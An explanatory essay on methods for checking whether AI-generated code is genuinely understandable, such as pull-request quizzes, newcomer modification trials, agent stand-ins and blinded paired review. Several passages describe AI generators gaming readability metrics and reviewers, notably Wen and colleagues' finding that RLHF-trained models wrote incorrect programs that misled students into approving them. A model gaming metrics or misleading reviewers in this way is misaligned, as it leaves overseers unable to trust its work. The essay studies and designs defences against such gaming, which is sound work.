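Some developers have built comprehension questions into the process for accepting code. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, with a "diff" that lists the lines added and removed. A reviewer usually approves the request before anyone merges it into the main codebase. These developers add a merge gate, an automatic check that blocks the merge until a condition is met, which here is passing a quiz.

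When a reviewer approves a pull request, *PR Quiz*, a tool by the developer dkamm, tests them with AI-written multiple-choice questions about it. By default, the tool skips changes of fewer than 100 lines and gives the reviewer 10 minutes and three attempts. If the same four-option question came back on each attempt, ruling out wrong answers would raise a guesser's chance of getting it right from 25% to 75%.

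*PR Guard*, which Mohammad released in 2025, tests the developer who submits a code change. A model generates three questions from the diff and posts them as a comment. The developer replies in writing, and the model grades whether the replies show understanding. Requiring written replies prevents the developer from guessing, as they could on a multiple-choice test, but Mohammad acknowledges that the developer can have another AI model write the replies.

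Such tools build their questions from the diff, so the questions tend to be about what is visible there. One sample question from a third tool, sphinx-ci, says that a change adds a new endpoint (an address through which other programs can reach the application) without any authentication, and asks what the risk is. Any experienced programmer could answer without opening the code. Another says that the default number of retries has gone from 3 to 0 and asks what will happen to existing users. That is a reasonable question, but it points out a change that readers would have had to notice themselves if they understood the pull request. The effects on other files, which a reviewer most needs to work out, may not be in the diff at all.

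None of these three tools appears to have a published evaluation. The launch post for PR Quiz, *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request* (2025), mentions only "limited testing", in which reasoning models wrote better questions. Mohammad reports no results and asks how one would test a model's grasp of complex code. The concern is fair. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) finds that coding agents can struggle to understand code, and a model that misreads a change may also write the wrong answer key.

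Evidence from teaching is mixed. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that instructors rejected about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions that AI models wrote for their data science courses. Some had wrong answers, and others had options that students could rule out without knowing the material. *AutoMCQ* (2025) describes a tool that questions students about their own programs, with a warning that the questions may be incorrect. Its developers use it only for ungraded practice.

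Balepur and colleagues had far fewer errors. Between 94% and 100% of the recall questions they checked were valid, depending on the type. However, they had limited what the model could do. For recall questions, it only wrote wrong options to go with real pieces of the student's code. For the others, it filled in templates that had fixed correct answers. One template asked for the purpose of the function that draws the game board, and the answer was always that it keeps the display consistent with the state of the game. Fixed answers are harmless in an experiment that each student takes once, but people would soon learn them if the questions were used in a daily merge gate.

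A generator could learn them too. If a team selected or trained a generator based on how often people passed the quiz on its pull requests, that process would favor code that makes the usual questions easy. For the shipping function, that might mean a comment such as "Changing the free-shipping limit affects US orders only." This answers a standard question about the effects of a change but omits the rule for heavy orders, which readers are more likely to get wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens. Even if it doesn't, a rising pass rate would be hard to interpret, because reviewers improve with practice and choose which changes to review. The gate also tests only the person and doesn't compare the code with an ordinary version of it.

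Questions based on running the code are harder to memorize. An engineer at Mergify, a company that makes tools for merging code, set up a daily quiz based on the software's test suite instead of the latest diff, and got three of the first ten questions right. Tests record what the code should return in particular situations, so the answer key doesn't depend on an AI model's interpretation of the code. A team could also run the code on new inputs each time to get a steady supply of questions with reliable answers. Readers would only be predicting outputs, though, so the team would still need people to write and check questions about the code's purpose and the effects of changes.

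## Asking a newcomer to modify the code

Developers mostly read code because they need to change it. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 50% to 90% of software costs, and that developers spend about 70% of their time understanding code before they can fix or extend it. Asking someone who did not write the code to make a working change is the comprehension check closest to this everyday use. The newcomer has to find the right part of the code alone, whereas a quiz has to point readers toward some part of it.

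Suppose the shop in the shipping example decides that heavy US orders should ship free when they total at least 200. In the original function, the line that charges 15 for heavy orders sits just above the free-shipping rule, so a newcomer can see that the new condition has to come before that charge. In the split-up version, a newcomer who looks for the free-shipping rule will find it in "handle" and may add the condition there. But heavy orders never reach "handle", because "process" has already charged them 15. A test order weighing 25 and totaling 250 would catch the mistake. If newcomers avoid it, the time they take could still show that one version is harder to work with.

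The person making the change can't be the code's author, who would partly be working from memory. A working change isn't perfect proof of understanding, since a developer can sometimes reach one by trial and error.

### A trial with a second developer

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on AI-assisted code. They recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, to work on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,000 lines that was deliberately not very well written. In Phase 1, 76 participants added a filter for total recipe time and fixed a planted bug, 39 of them with an AI assistant and 37 without. In Phase 2, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving, without AI help. Forty received AI-assisted code and 35 received code written without AI. A solution counted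 only if it passed acceptance tests.

Random assignment in Phase 2 made the two groups of newcomers comparable. It did not make the two groups who wrote the code in Phase 1 comparable, because only participants who already preferred AI assistants used them, and this group included more Java beginners. Borg and colleagues adjusted for the Phase 1 participants' Java skill and AI experience in part of their analysis.

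| Outcome in Phase 2 | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 points) |
| Mean perceived productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

CodeHealth is a score from CodeScene, the software company that employs Borg. It falls when a file contains structural problems such as deep nesting or duplicated code. Test coverage is the share of lines that the project's tests run.

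None of these differences was statistically significant, but the preprint's abstract described "a modest speedup in subsequent evolution" and highlighted a significant gain in CodeHealth when the first developer was a habitual AI user. The abstract of the final version, *Echoes of AI* (*Empirical Software Engineering*, 2026), is more cautious. It reports no significant differences in completion time or code quality and describes any improvements as "at most small and highly uncertain".

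The cautious wording fits the data better. In a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely effect, newcomers needed an estimated 12.6% less time on code that habitual AI users had written with an assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 46% less time to 33% more. The probability of any speedup was 76% with a neutral starting assumption and below 40% with a pessimistic one. The CodeHealth gain of 0.10 points for habitual AI users held up under different assumptions, but CodeHealth is a readability metric, so a higher score doesn't establish that newcomers found the code easier to change.

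Phase 1 also suggests how such a score can rise without helping the next developer. CodeHealth was a length-weighted average over all the project's files. The two highest scores in Phase 1 went to participants whose AI tools had added 10,788 and 3,094 lines, more than the whole original application. About 90% of the larger addition consisted of documentation comments, tests and a styling library. That much clean new code can outweigh a difficult method that nobody has improved.

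In another case, CodeHealth did not count a superficial edit as a fix. The search method that everyone had to change contained several separate blocks of nested conditions. Of the participants working without AI, 38% did not fix this problem. They typically moved the block into a new method, much like the split in the shipping example, and CodeScene's analyzer recorded the problem as unchanged.

### What the trial could have missed

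Borg and colleagues planned for at least 128 newcomers in Phase 2 but got 75. They calculated how likely a trial of this size was to detect effects of different sizes, measured in standard deviations. If the outcome is roughly normally distributed, each effect size corresponds to a probability that a randomly chosen newcomer working on the easier code would finish before one working on the harder code.

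| True effect (standard deviations) | Newcomer with easier code finishes first | Chance that the trial detects the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% of the time | 17% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.66 | 68% | 80% |

In the trial, newcomers with AI-assisted code finished first in about 54% of such comparisons. The trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and it had little better than an even chance of detecting one of 0.5. The confidence interval for completion time includes a slowdown of 38 minutes, or 22% of the median for code written without AI. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI-assisted code adds half an hour to a three-hour task, which would be a serious readability problem.

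The true chances of detection were probably a little lower than those in the table. The 75 newcomers worked from only 51 different solutions, so some of them had the same code. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to Phase 2 submitted a valid solution. If some of the others gave up because the code was confusing, the completion times leave out the people who had the most trouble.

Much of the variation in time had little to do with the code. Many participants had not used modern Java before or struggled to set up the application on their own computers. The instructions asked for "a high level of quality" without defining it, so some people rewrote large parts of the application and others did the minimum. One newcomer spent 13 hours on the task and another 12 to 16 hours studying the technology. Another newcomer spent an hour and a half but thought the code changes had taken less than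 five minutes. About half of all participants worked in more than one sitting, and Borg and colleagues had to replace many recorded times with participants' estimates.

A team checking for gaming could remove much of this noise by providing a working development environment, starting the timer only after a practice change, and telling newcomers to stop as soon as the tests pass. The task would be less like ordinary work, where developers also decide how much to tidy up, but the measured time would be closer to the time spent understanding and editing the code.

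The trial took place in late 2024, mostly with code-completion and chat tools. Nobody optimized their output for CodeHealth during the experiment, so the trial provides evidence about early AI assistance rather than gaming. The same design would test for gaming if half the newcomers received code optimized for a readability metric and the other half received ordinary code from the same generator.

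### Replacing the newcomer with an agent

Recruiting 75 developers for a two- or three-hour task is slow, but an AI agent can attempt a similar change at any time. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used agents as the newcomers in an experiment called CodeThread, which compares human-written code with agent-written code.

CodeThread builds on existing benchmarks, in which each task consists of a real code repository, a written request for a fix or feature, and tests that show whether a solution works. The researchers removed the contents of the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent then rewrote them from a description of what was missing. This gave two versions of the starting code, one with the original human-written functions and one with the agent's. The agent's version had to pass the tests for existing behavior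 and fail the tests for the requested change, to ensure that it had not already solved the next task.

The same AI model then attempted the same requested change once on each version, with the same tests. A consistent difference in success should therefore come from who wrote the functions it was given. The measure of success was the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks in which the final code passed all the tests.

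Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages, and tested four models. Some of the rewritten functions failed the initial checks, so the main comparison uses the 406 tasks for which all four models produced a valid starting version. Each figure below is the resolve rate on agent-written code minus the rate on human-written code, in percentage points.

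| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks that often involve several files. GLM 4.7's resolve rate there fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. Agents did as well or better on agent-written code in the other four comparisons, but two of these came from FeatBench, where only 16 tasks remained. Claude's gain of 6.2 points there amounts to one task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points amounts to two.

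The effect also varied greatly between models. Over all 406 tasks, GLM solved 212 when it built on human-written code and 173 when it built on its own code. GPT-5 solved 187 either way, so a test with GPT-5 alone would have found no overall difference.

Without the restriction to shared tasks, there were about 2,500 pairs of attempts. In 454 of them, the agent succeeded on only one version, and in 64.3% of these it was the human-written one. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because each model made only one attempt per version and an agent can succeed and then fail on identical code. But chance alone would favor each version about equally often, so it is unlikely to explain a split of roughly 292 to 162, even though the same task can appear under several models.

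### Why agent-written code did worse

Patel and colleagues looked for features that predicted whether human-written or agent-written code would win. Their statistical model included four common metrics: cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, number of lines, and a measure of how many operators and operands the code contains. No difference between the two starting versions on any of these metrics helped predict the winner. The estimates are imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible, but these metrics would not have given a team clear warning of which version would lose.

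Small differences in behavior were more informative. Human-written code was more likely to win when the agent's version handled invalid inputs or errors differently from the original. In the shipping function, for example, an agent might replace `order.weight`, which stops with an error if the order has no weight, with `getattr(order, "weight", 0)`, which uses zero instead. Both versions have the same cyclomatic and cognitive complexity, and both pass every test in which the orders have weights. But a developer or agent who doesn't notice the default will probably get the next change wrong if it depends on detecting incomplete orders.

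A difference of this kind multiplied the odds that the human-written version would win by 1.83. The human-written version also tended to win when the agent added fewer lines to it in the second step than to the agent-written version. But the full model explained only a small part of the pattern. An AI judge examined 262 of the cases in which the human-written version won and the two starting versions differed meaningfully. It attributed the failed test to that difference in 20.6% of them and judged the failure unrelated in 74.4%.

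The result therefore may not be mainly about readability. The people who wrote the requests and tests were working with the human-written version, so code that behaves slightly differently can fail even if it is clear. A comparison of two AI-written versions wouldn't favor a human author, but the versions could still behave differently in ways no one has noticed. Before blaming readability for a failed change, a team should run both versions on missing, empty and badly formed inputs to confirm that they respond the same way.

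### Agents as stand-ins for human readers

Apart from speed, an agent's main advantage over a person is that it can start again without remembering its first attempt. The same agent can therefore try both versions of a function many times, so differences in skill between readers don't affect the comparison. Unlike an AI judge that only rates code, the agent also has to produce a change that works.

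These advantages matter only if agents have trouble with the same code as people, and there is some evidence that they do. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' brain activity as they read clean and confusing code with a language model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts each next piece of text. Perplexity tended to rise where the brain responses indicated confusion, and larger rises went with stronger responses.

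In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to restructure 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests without changing their behavior. Half of the programs had a CodeHealth score of at least 9, which CodeScene classes as healthy, and half scored lower. The table shows how often the restructured programs failed their tests.

| Model or agent | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
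|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

Every model broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code. CodeScene designed CodeHealth to reflect how hard code is for people to understand, and earlier work by the same research group found that it agrees well with expert judgments of maintainability. The result therefore suggests that some structural problems make code harder for both people and AI models to work with.

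This evidence is limited because the programs were contest solutions, which are unlike most production code, and nobody had optimized them for CodeHealth. CodeHealth also only weakly predicted whether a particular program would break. Perplexity had almost no relation to CodeHealth across whole files, which seems to conflict with Abdelsalam and colleagues' findings, but Borg, Tornhill and colleagues suggest that averaging over a file may hide short confusing passages.

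The differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were not statistically significant, but bad structure may still affect strong models. The researchers tested these two on only 1,000 programs, and their relative reductions in failures (17% and 27%) were similar to those of the weaker models. A strong agent fails so rarely that a team needs many more tasks to see a difference. Newer agents are stronger still, so success rates may become less useful for detecting bad structure.

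Measuring effort as well as success may help. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in how many issues SonarQube found. In three pairs, an agent had made clean code messier, and in the other three, an agent had cleaned up messy code. Claude Code attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each side, 660 trials in total. Its success rate did not change, although the messier side of every pair had at least three times as many issues. On the cleaner side, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. An agent's extra rereading may be similar to a person's extra reading time.

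In the three cleaned-up repositories, too, a metric improved faster than the quality it is supposed to reflect. The cleaning agent removed 72% to 88% of the issues SonarQube had listed, but cognitive complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5% to 9%. Trivedi and Schmitt, who work for SonarQube's maker, note that moving code into new methods spreads complexity without eliminating it.

Some changes that matter to people may make no difference to an agent. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* cites earlier research which found that language models benefit from clear structure but not from formatting meant for human readers. An agent might therefore be unaffected if a generator's formatting got worse. An agent can also read "process" and "handle" in the shipping example almost instantly, while a person has to jump between them and remember the conditions. Comments can create the same problem.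 In *Echoes of AI*, 79% of the AI-assisted developers in Phase 1 added comments, compared with 54% of the others. Borg and colleagues warn that superficial AI-written comments may help a model that edits the code later but are of little use to people.

How well an agent represents human readers also depends on who those readers are. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) found that language models' understanding of code was closer to professional developers' than to students'. An agent could therefore miss problems that would stop a junior developer. The paper recommends treating models as "collaborators rather than replacements" in understanding code.

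In the projects examined in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), human developers made about 83% of the later changes to AI-generated files. These files changed less often than human-written ones. They may have been of higher quality, or developers may have rarely used them or avoided them because they were hard to understand. Maintenance records alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

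In a gaming check, agents are therefore most useful for finding code for human newcomers to test. If an agent repeatedly fails with the optimized version or rereads it more than the original, and both versions behave the same, the team has good reason to give that code to newcomers. People may still find the optimized version harder when the agent handles both equally well, so the team should also give newcomers a random sample of that code.

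## Reviewer approval and side-by-side comparison

A reviewer can usually read a function faster than a newcomer can change it, so a team may prefer to ask reviewers whether generated code is clear. But a generator can win more approval without writing better code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programs that reviewers had to judge as correct or incorrect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgments.

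### Approval of incorrect programs

The experiment used the model DeepSeek-Coder-7B and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot, people judging programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

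Ten students with Python experience then judged whether programs the model wrote for 250 problems, before and after this training, were correct. They had up to ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. The students did not know which version of the model had written a program, and none of them saw the same problem twice. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set of tests.

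| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The second row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of correct programs can't explain the increase. Careless reviewing can't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

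Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. The incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one example, the original model had put its mistake in a short helper function, where it was easy to find. The trained model's program had no helper functions and used nested loops and conditions. It passed the students' own tests, which they relied on, but only 26.8% of the full set.

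The experiment is not an example of readability gaming, because the training did not target readability and the students were judging correctness. But the model gained their approval without ever seeing them or their tests. It trained on a simple imitation of how people check programs, and the students missed the same kinds of errors that the imitation missed. Training on a readability metric could win reviewers' approval in the same way if the metric rewards features that reviewers also like, such as comments, whether or not those features help anyone understand the code.

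Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had the full tests. They would have concluded from the students' approval alone that the model had improved. A human check therefore needs a known right answer. The training signal also needs to be sound. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it wrote more correct programs, and its incorrect ones misled people far less often.

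Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiments' code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and "highly prone to reward hacking". They corrected one of the experiments, which also covered question answering, and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. A reader's comment on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, reports that Wen considers the setup realistic.

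The criticism weakens the case that ordinary training leads to this result, but bugs in training would not change how the students responded to the programs they saw. The human evidence is also limited: there were only ten students, they used nearly all of their ten minutes, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment is best read as a demonstration that approval can fail in this way, but it provides little evidence about how often it does.

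### How a paired review works

Reviewers who are asked to approve code decide whether it is good enough, and their answers depend on their individual standards. In a paired review, they compare two versions of the same code and choose the one that is easier to understand.

Suppose a team wants to compare the original shipping function with the version split into "process" and "handle". It runs the same tests on both, then removes anything that identifies the author or the generator, along with all complexity scores and linter warnings. Each reviewer sees the two versions labeled A and B, in an order randomized for each reviewer. The reviewer chooses A, B or "no clear difference" and gives a reason that refers to particular lines, such as "I had to open three functions to find the domestic charge", rather than a general judgment such as "B is cleaner".

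The two versions have to behave the same, and an AI model asked only to improve readability can't be trusted to ensure that. In *Revisiting code readability improvement with LLMs* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026), three AI models rewrote 500 Java methods to make them more readable. Two of the researchers inspected each rewrite and found that the models had changed the code's behavior in 11.4% to 16.2% of cases. In one rewrite, a model added an instruction that deleted a line break from the returned text. The researchers compared readability only for the 342 methods whose behavior all three models had preserved. Without that step, a reviewer might prefer a version for being shorter when the only reason it is shorter is a missing check.

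### Relative and absolute judgments

*From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) provides fuller evidence that relative judgments are easier to predict than absolute ones. It replicates and extends an experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues on predicting how well people understand code. It tests ten kinds of model, including two language models, instead of the original six, and also has the models compare snippets. The data are the original experiment's readings of 50 Java methods and 121 students' readability ratings of 100 shorter snippets.

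In the absolute task, a model predicted the average human result for one snippet, such as its readability rating or whether readers tended to answer questions about it correctly. In the relative task, it predicted which of two snippets had the better average, or whether they were equal. De Silva and colleagues compared each model with guessing, either at random or by always giving the most common answer. Only 48% of the trained models beat guessing on the absolute task, compared with 96.8% on the relative task, where they beat it by up to 159.8%.

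These results support paired review only indirectly, because nobody in the data compared two snippets side by side. De Silva and colleagues inferred which snippet was easier from separate readings. Each pair also contained different pieces of code rather than two versions of one function.

The advantage of relative prediction was less consistent when the models had to predict one person's judgment instead of an average. It gave the larger improvement over guessing in 48 of 70 combinations of model and outcome. A team should therefore collect several reviewers' choices before drawing a conclusion about a generator.

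Reviewers also need a way to report a tie. De Silva and colleagues repeated the relative task with a looser definition of "equal", which for most snippets covered differences of up to two readers in nine. On perceived understanding, GPT-5.4 went from 42.4% better than guessing to 56.2% worse. The prompt did not include the new definition, so the model may have kept choosing a winner based on small differences in syntax. Human reviewers who must choose A or B will presumably do something similar when the versions are equally clear.

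### What to hide and what to randomize

The metric's score has to be hidden from reviewers because seeing it can change the judgment that is supposed to check the metric. In Wyrich and colleagues' experiment with invented difficulty scores, ratings moved by almost half the difference between the displayed scores. If a tool showed a complexity score beside each version in a paired review, the version with the better score would probably gain votes for that reason alone.

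The size of the effect could differ in a paired review. Each student saw the same score beside every method, and no group worked without a score. The instructor had also used two practice examples to show that the metric seemed to work. But developers have similar reasons to trust the scores in their own tools, so the demonstration does not make the experiment unrealistic.

Beliefs about where a solution came from can also affect ratings. Wyrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12 software practitioners took part in a process that ignored all of their decisions. Believing that they had influenced the automatically generated solution raised their ratings of it by 68%. Feeling involved is different from seeing an "AI-written" label, but the result is still a good reason to exclude reviewers who wrote the prompt or worked on the generator. Removing names may not hide the origin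 completely, since reviewers may recognize patterns typical of a generator, such as a comment above every line.

Random order matters because reading one version teaches the reviewer what the function does, which makes the other version easier to follow. If the optimized version always came second, it would have an unfair advantage.

AI judges can be sensitive to order even though they receive both versions at once. De Silva and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on pairs in which the snippet that more people said they understood had also misled more people. A snippet misled a reader who claimed to understand it and then missed at least one of three questions. The AI judges were wrong on about 66% of 731 pairs when the more misleading snippet came first and about 77% when it came second. De Silva and colleagues report these figures to show that the judges follow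 appearances, but the two sets contain the same pairs in opposite orders, so a judge that ignored order would have had the same error rate in both.

A team that uses an AI judge can show it every pair in both orders and count a preference only if the judge picks the same version both times. This removes inconsistent choices, but it can't correct a judge that picks the misleading snippet in both orders.

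Length is harder to deal with because reviewers can see it. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned to write longer but worse answers when trained on an automatic judge built from users' upvotes. People may also prefer longer code. In the study by Vitale and colleagues, three of the researchers scored four rewrites of each method without knowing who or what had produced them. The rewrites appeared in random positions, and the scores ran from −4 (much less readable than the original) to 4 (much more readable).

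| Source of the rewrite | Overall rank | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 2 | 17.2 |
| Original project's developer | 3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained on developers' edits | 4 | 3.6 |

The ranking follows the size of the rewrite exactly, and most of the changed lines were additions. In direct comparisons, the raters preferred GPT-4.1's version to the developer's 64% of the time and the developer's version 14% of the time; the rest were ties. The larger rewrites may have been clearer. In one example, GPT-4.1 gave descriptive names to the parts of a complicated condition, while the developer only added parentheses. But the raters did not answer questions about the code, so their scores could reflect either better explanations or a general preference for more visible work. A team running paired reviews should record the length of both versions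 and check whether raters tend to prefer the longer one regardless of which generator wrote it.

Written reasons can help explain such a pattern. If most reviewers who prefer the optimized version mention its comments, the team can remove the comments from both versions and ask new reviewers to compare them. Reasons can also expose reviewers who are not reading the code. Wen and colleagues hired 20 students, read their practice verdicts, reasons and tests, and kept ten for the experiment. They removed those who were very careless or whose answers seemed to come from ChatGPT.

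### What disagreement can reveal

Competent reviewers often disagree. Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for close ratings. Kadam and the second engineer who rated the analyzer loop's code reached a weighted kappa of 0.63, so they differed fairly often even though they rated the same outputs on the same scale.

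Security is no easier to judge. For *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), two software engineering experts with seven and eight years of experience labeled 50 AI-written programs as secure or not. They agreed on 33, or 66%. One expert called 30 programs secure and the other 17, so they would have agreed on about 47% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (66 − 47) / (100 − 47), or about 0.36.

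Most of the disagreement came from different standards. In 15 of the 17 disputed cases, the same expert was more lenient. This is a serious problem for separate approvals, because a generator would seem to improve if the lenient expert reviewed more of its later code. In a paired review, each person applies the same standard to both versions, so differences in strictness largely cancel out.

Raters with different tastes can disagree about many individual methods and still agree about which generator they prefer, provided that they compare enough methods. Two of Vitale and colleagues' three raters agreed well with each other, with a kappa of about 0.72, but their agreement with the third was about 0. For one method, the third rater preferred a version with simple indentation changes, while the others preferred a larger restructuring with new names and comments. All three still ranked GPT-4.1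 first overall.

How often reviewers disagree is also informative. Suppose one version is clearer, and two reviewers each pick it independently with the same probability. The table shows how often they agree and how often they are right when they agree.

| Chance that each reviewer picks the clearer version | Reviewers agree | Shared choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 69% |
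| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |

If reviewers agree only about half of the time, they probably can't see a difference, or they look for different things. When agreement is well above half, a shared choice is much more reliable than one person's. (These figures leave out ties, which a team would count separately.)

A team can use reviewer agreement in two ways. For individual functions, it can accept the version both reviewers prefer and send disputed pairs to readers for a fuller comprehension check. Across rounds, it can track the agreement rate on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose reviewers agree on 80% of pairs in the first round, nearly always in favor of the optimized version, but on only 50% of pairs comparing the third round with the second. If the readability metric rose by the same amount each time, the later gains probably come from edits that make no visible difference to readers.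 That would be a warning sign of gaming, even though nobody had called the new code worse.

When two reviewers disagree, the version each one picks helps explain why. If one reviewer picks the optimized version in nearly every disputed pair, the reviewers probably have different tastes, and their written reasons should show what each values. If each reviewer picks it in about half of the disputed pairs, the versions are more likely to be equally clear.

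Reviewers need to record their choices before they discuss a pair. Wyrich and colleagues give the example of planning poker, a method for estimating the effort of software tasks in which team members hide their initial estimates so that nobody anchors on a colleague's number. Reviewers who talk first will agree more often, but their agreement will be weak evidence about the code.

### Preference for code that only looks clear

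The main objection to paired review is that two reviewers can agree without understanding the code, because they can share the same mistaken impression. They may choose the version that looks familiar, with tidy formatting, short functions and plenty of comments, without noticing that they have misunderstood it. A generator that learned to produce code with this look would win paired reviews as well as raise its readability score.

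In the data from Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment, De Silva and colleagues count 304 readings in which people said they understood a method. In 227 of them, about three in four, the reader missed at least one of the three questions. Requiring three correct answers is stricter than requiring two, and some of those readers probably understood the method well enough for ordinary work. Still, a reviewer's belief that they understood the code is weak evidence that they understood it completely.

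AI judges seem to rely on the same impressions. Both language models in De Silva and colleagues' experiment did better than guessing at predicting which snippet people would claim to understand, but worse than guessing at predicting which would mislead fewer people. Part of this difference arises because the researchers counted readers as misled only if they claimed to understand the snippet. GPT-5.4 also ran with its reasoning switched off, and a model that traced the code step by step might do better.

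Comments can influence people whether or not they need the help. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem on their own. The programmers then received a correct AI-written solution, with or without comments, and could use it to revise their work. Those who received comments adopted significantly more of the AI's code, not counting the comments themselves. The programmers' expertise made no clear difference.

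The comments may have helped people understand the solution, in which case adopting more of it was reasonable. Li and colleagues cite one experiment in which comments made readers faster and more accurate, and another in which even poor comments made code seem more readable. A preference for commented code fits both findings, so it can't show whether the comments in a particular function are useful.

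One way to find out is to add a comprehension question to each comparison, such as what the shipping function charges for a US order that weighs 25 and totals 60.

If reviewers see both versions before they answer the comprehension question, the clearer one can help them understand the other, and their answers reveal little about either. It is better to show one version alone, ask the question and record the time, then show the second version and ask which is easier to understand. Because the order is random, about half of the reviewers answer from the optimized version and half from the ordinary one, so the team can compare answers fairly and also get a preference from every reviewer. The first version may seem more familiar because reviewers have already worked through it, but the random order spreads that advantage evenly across both versions.

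The team can then compare preferences with answers across many functions.

| Version that reviewers prefer | Answers from the optimized version, compared with the ordinary one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | More often right | The code has become clearer |
| Optimized | Less often right | The code looks clearer but misleads readers |
| Neither | About equally often right | The metric has risen without a visible benefit |
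| Ordinary | About equally often right | Reviewers dislike the style, or the code takes more effort to read |

Answer times can help interpret the last row. If reviewers are just as accurate but slower with the optimized version, they probably dislike it because it takes more effort to understand. If their times are also the same, their dislike may only be a matter of taste.

A single review is not conclusive because the reviewer can guess the answer to the comprehension question or happen to understand the one rule it covers. The results become useful only when the team pools many pairs. Each reviewer also answers only once per function, after seeing one version, so differences in understanding are harder to detect than differences in preference. If reviewers clearly prefer the optimized version but there are still too few answers to compare, the team does not yet know whether reviewers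 understand that version better.

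## How fast training exploits a fixed judge

How often a team needs comprehension checks and paired reviews depends on how quickly its generator can learn to exploit the readability metric. The generator can learn this only if its scores influence it. If its weights are fixed and it never receives its scores or anything based on them, running a linter on its code every day for a year won't change the next function it writes.

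### Channels of learning

| Channel | How scores affect the code | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely | In every later use of the model |
| Best-of-n selection | A ranker discards low-scoring outputs | One task; the model does not change |
| Feedback within a session | The model reads its scores or warnings and revises the code | Until the session ends |
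| Stored instructions | A saved prompt or file describes what scores well | Until someone edits it |
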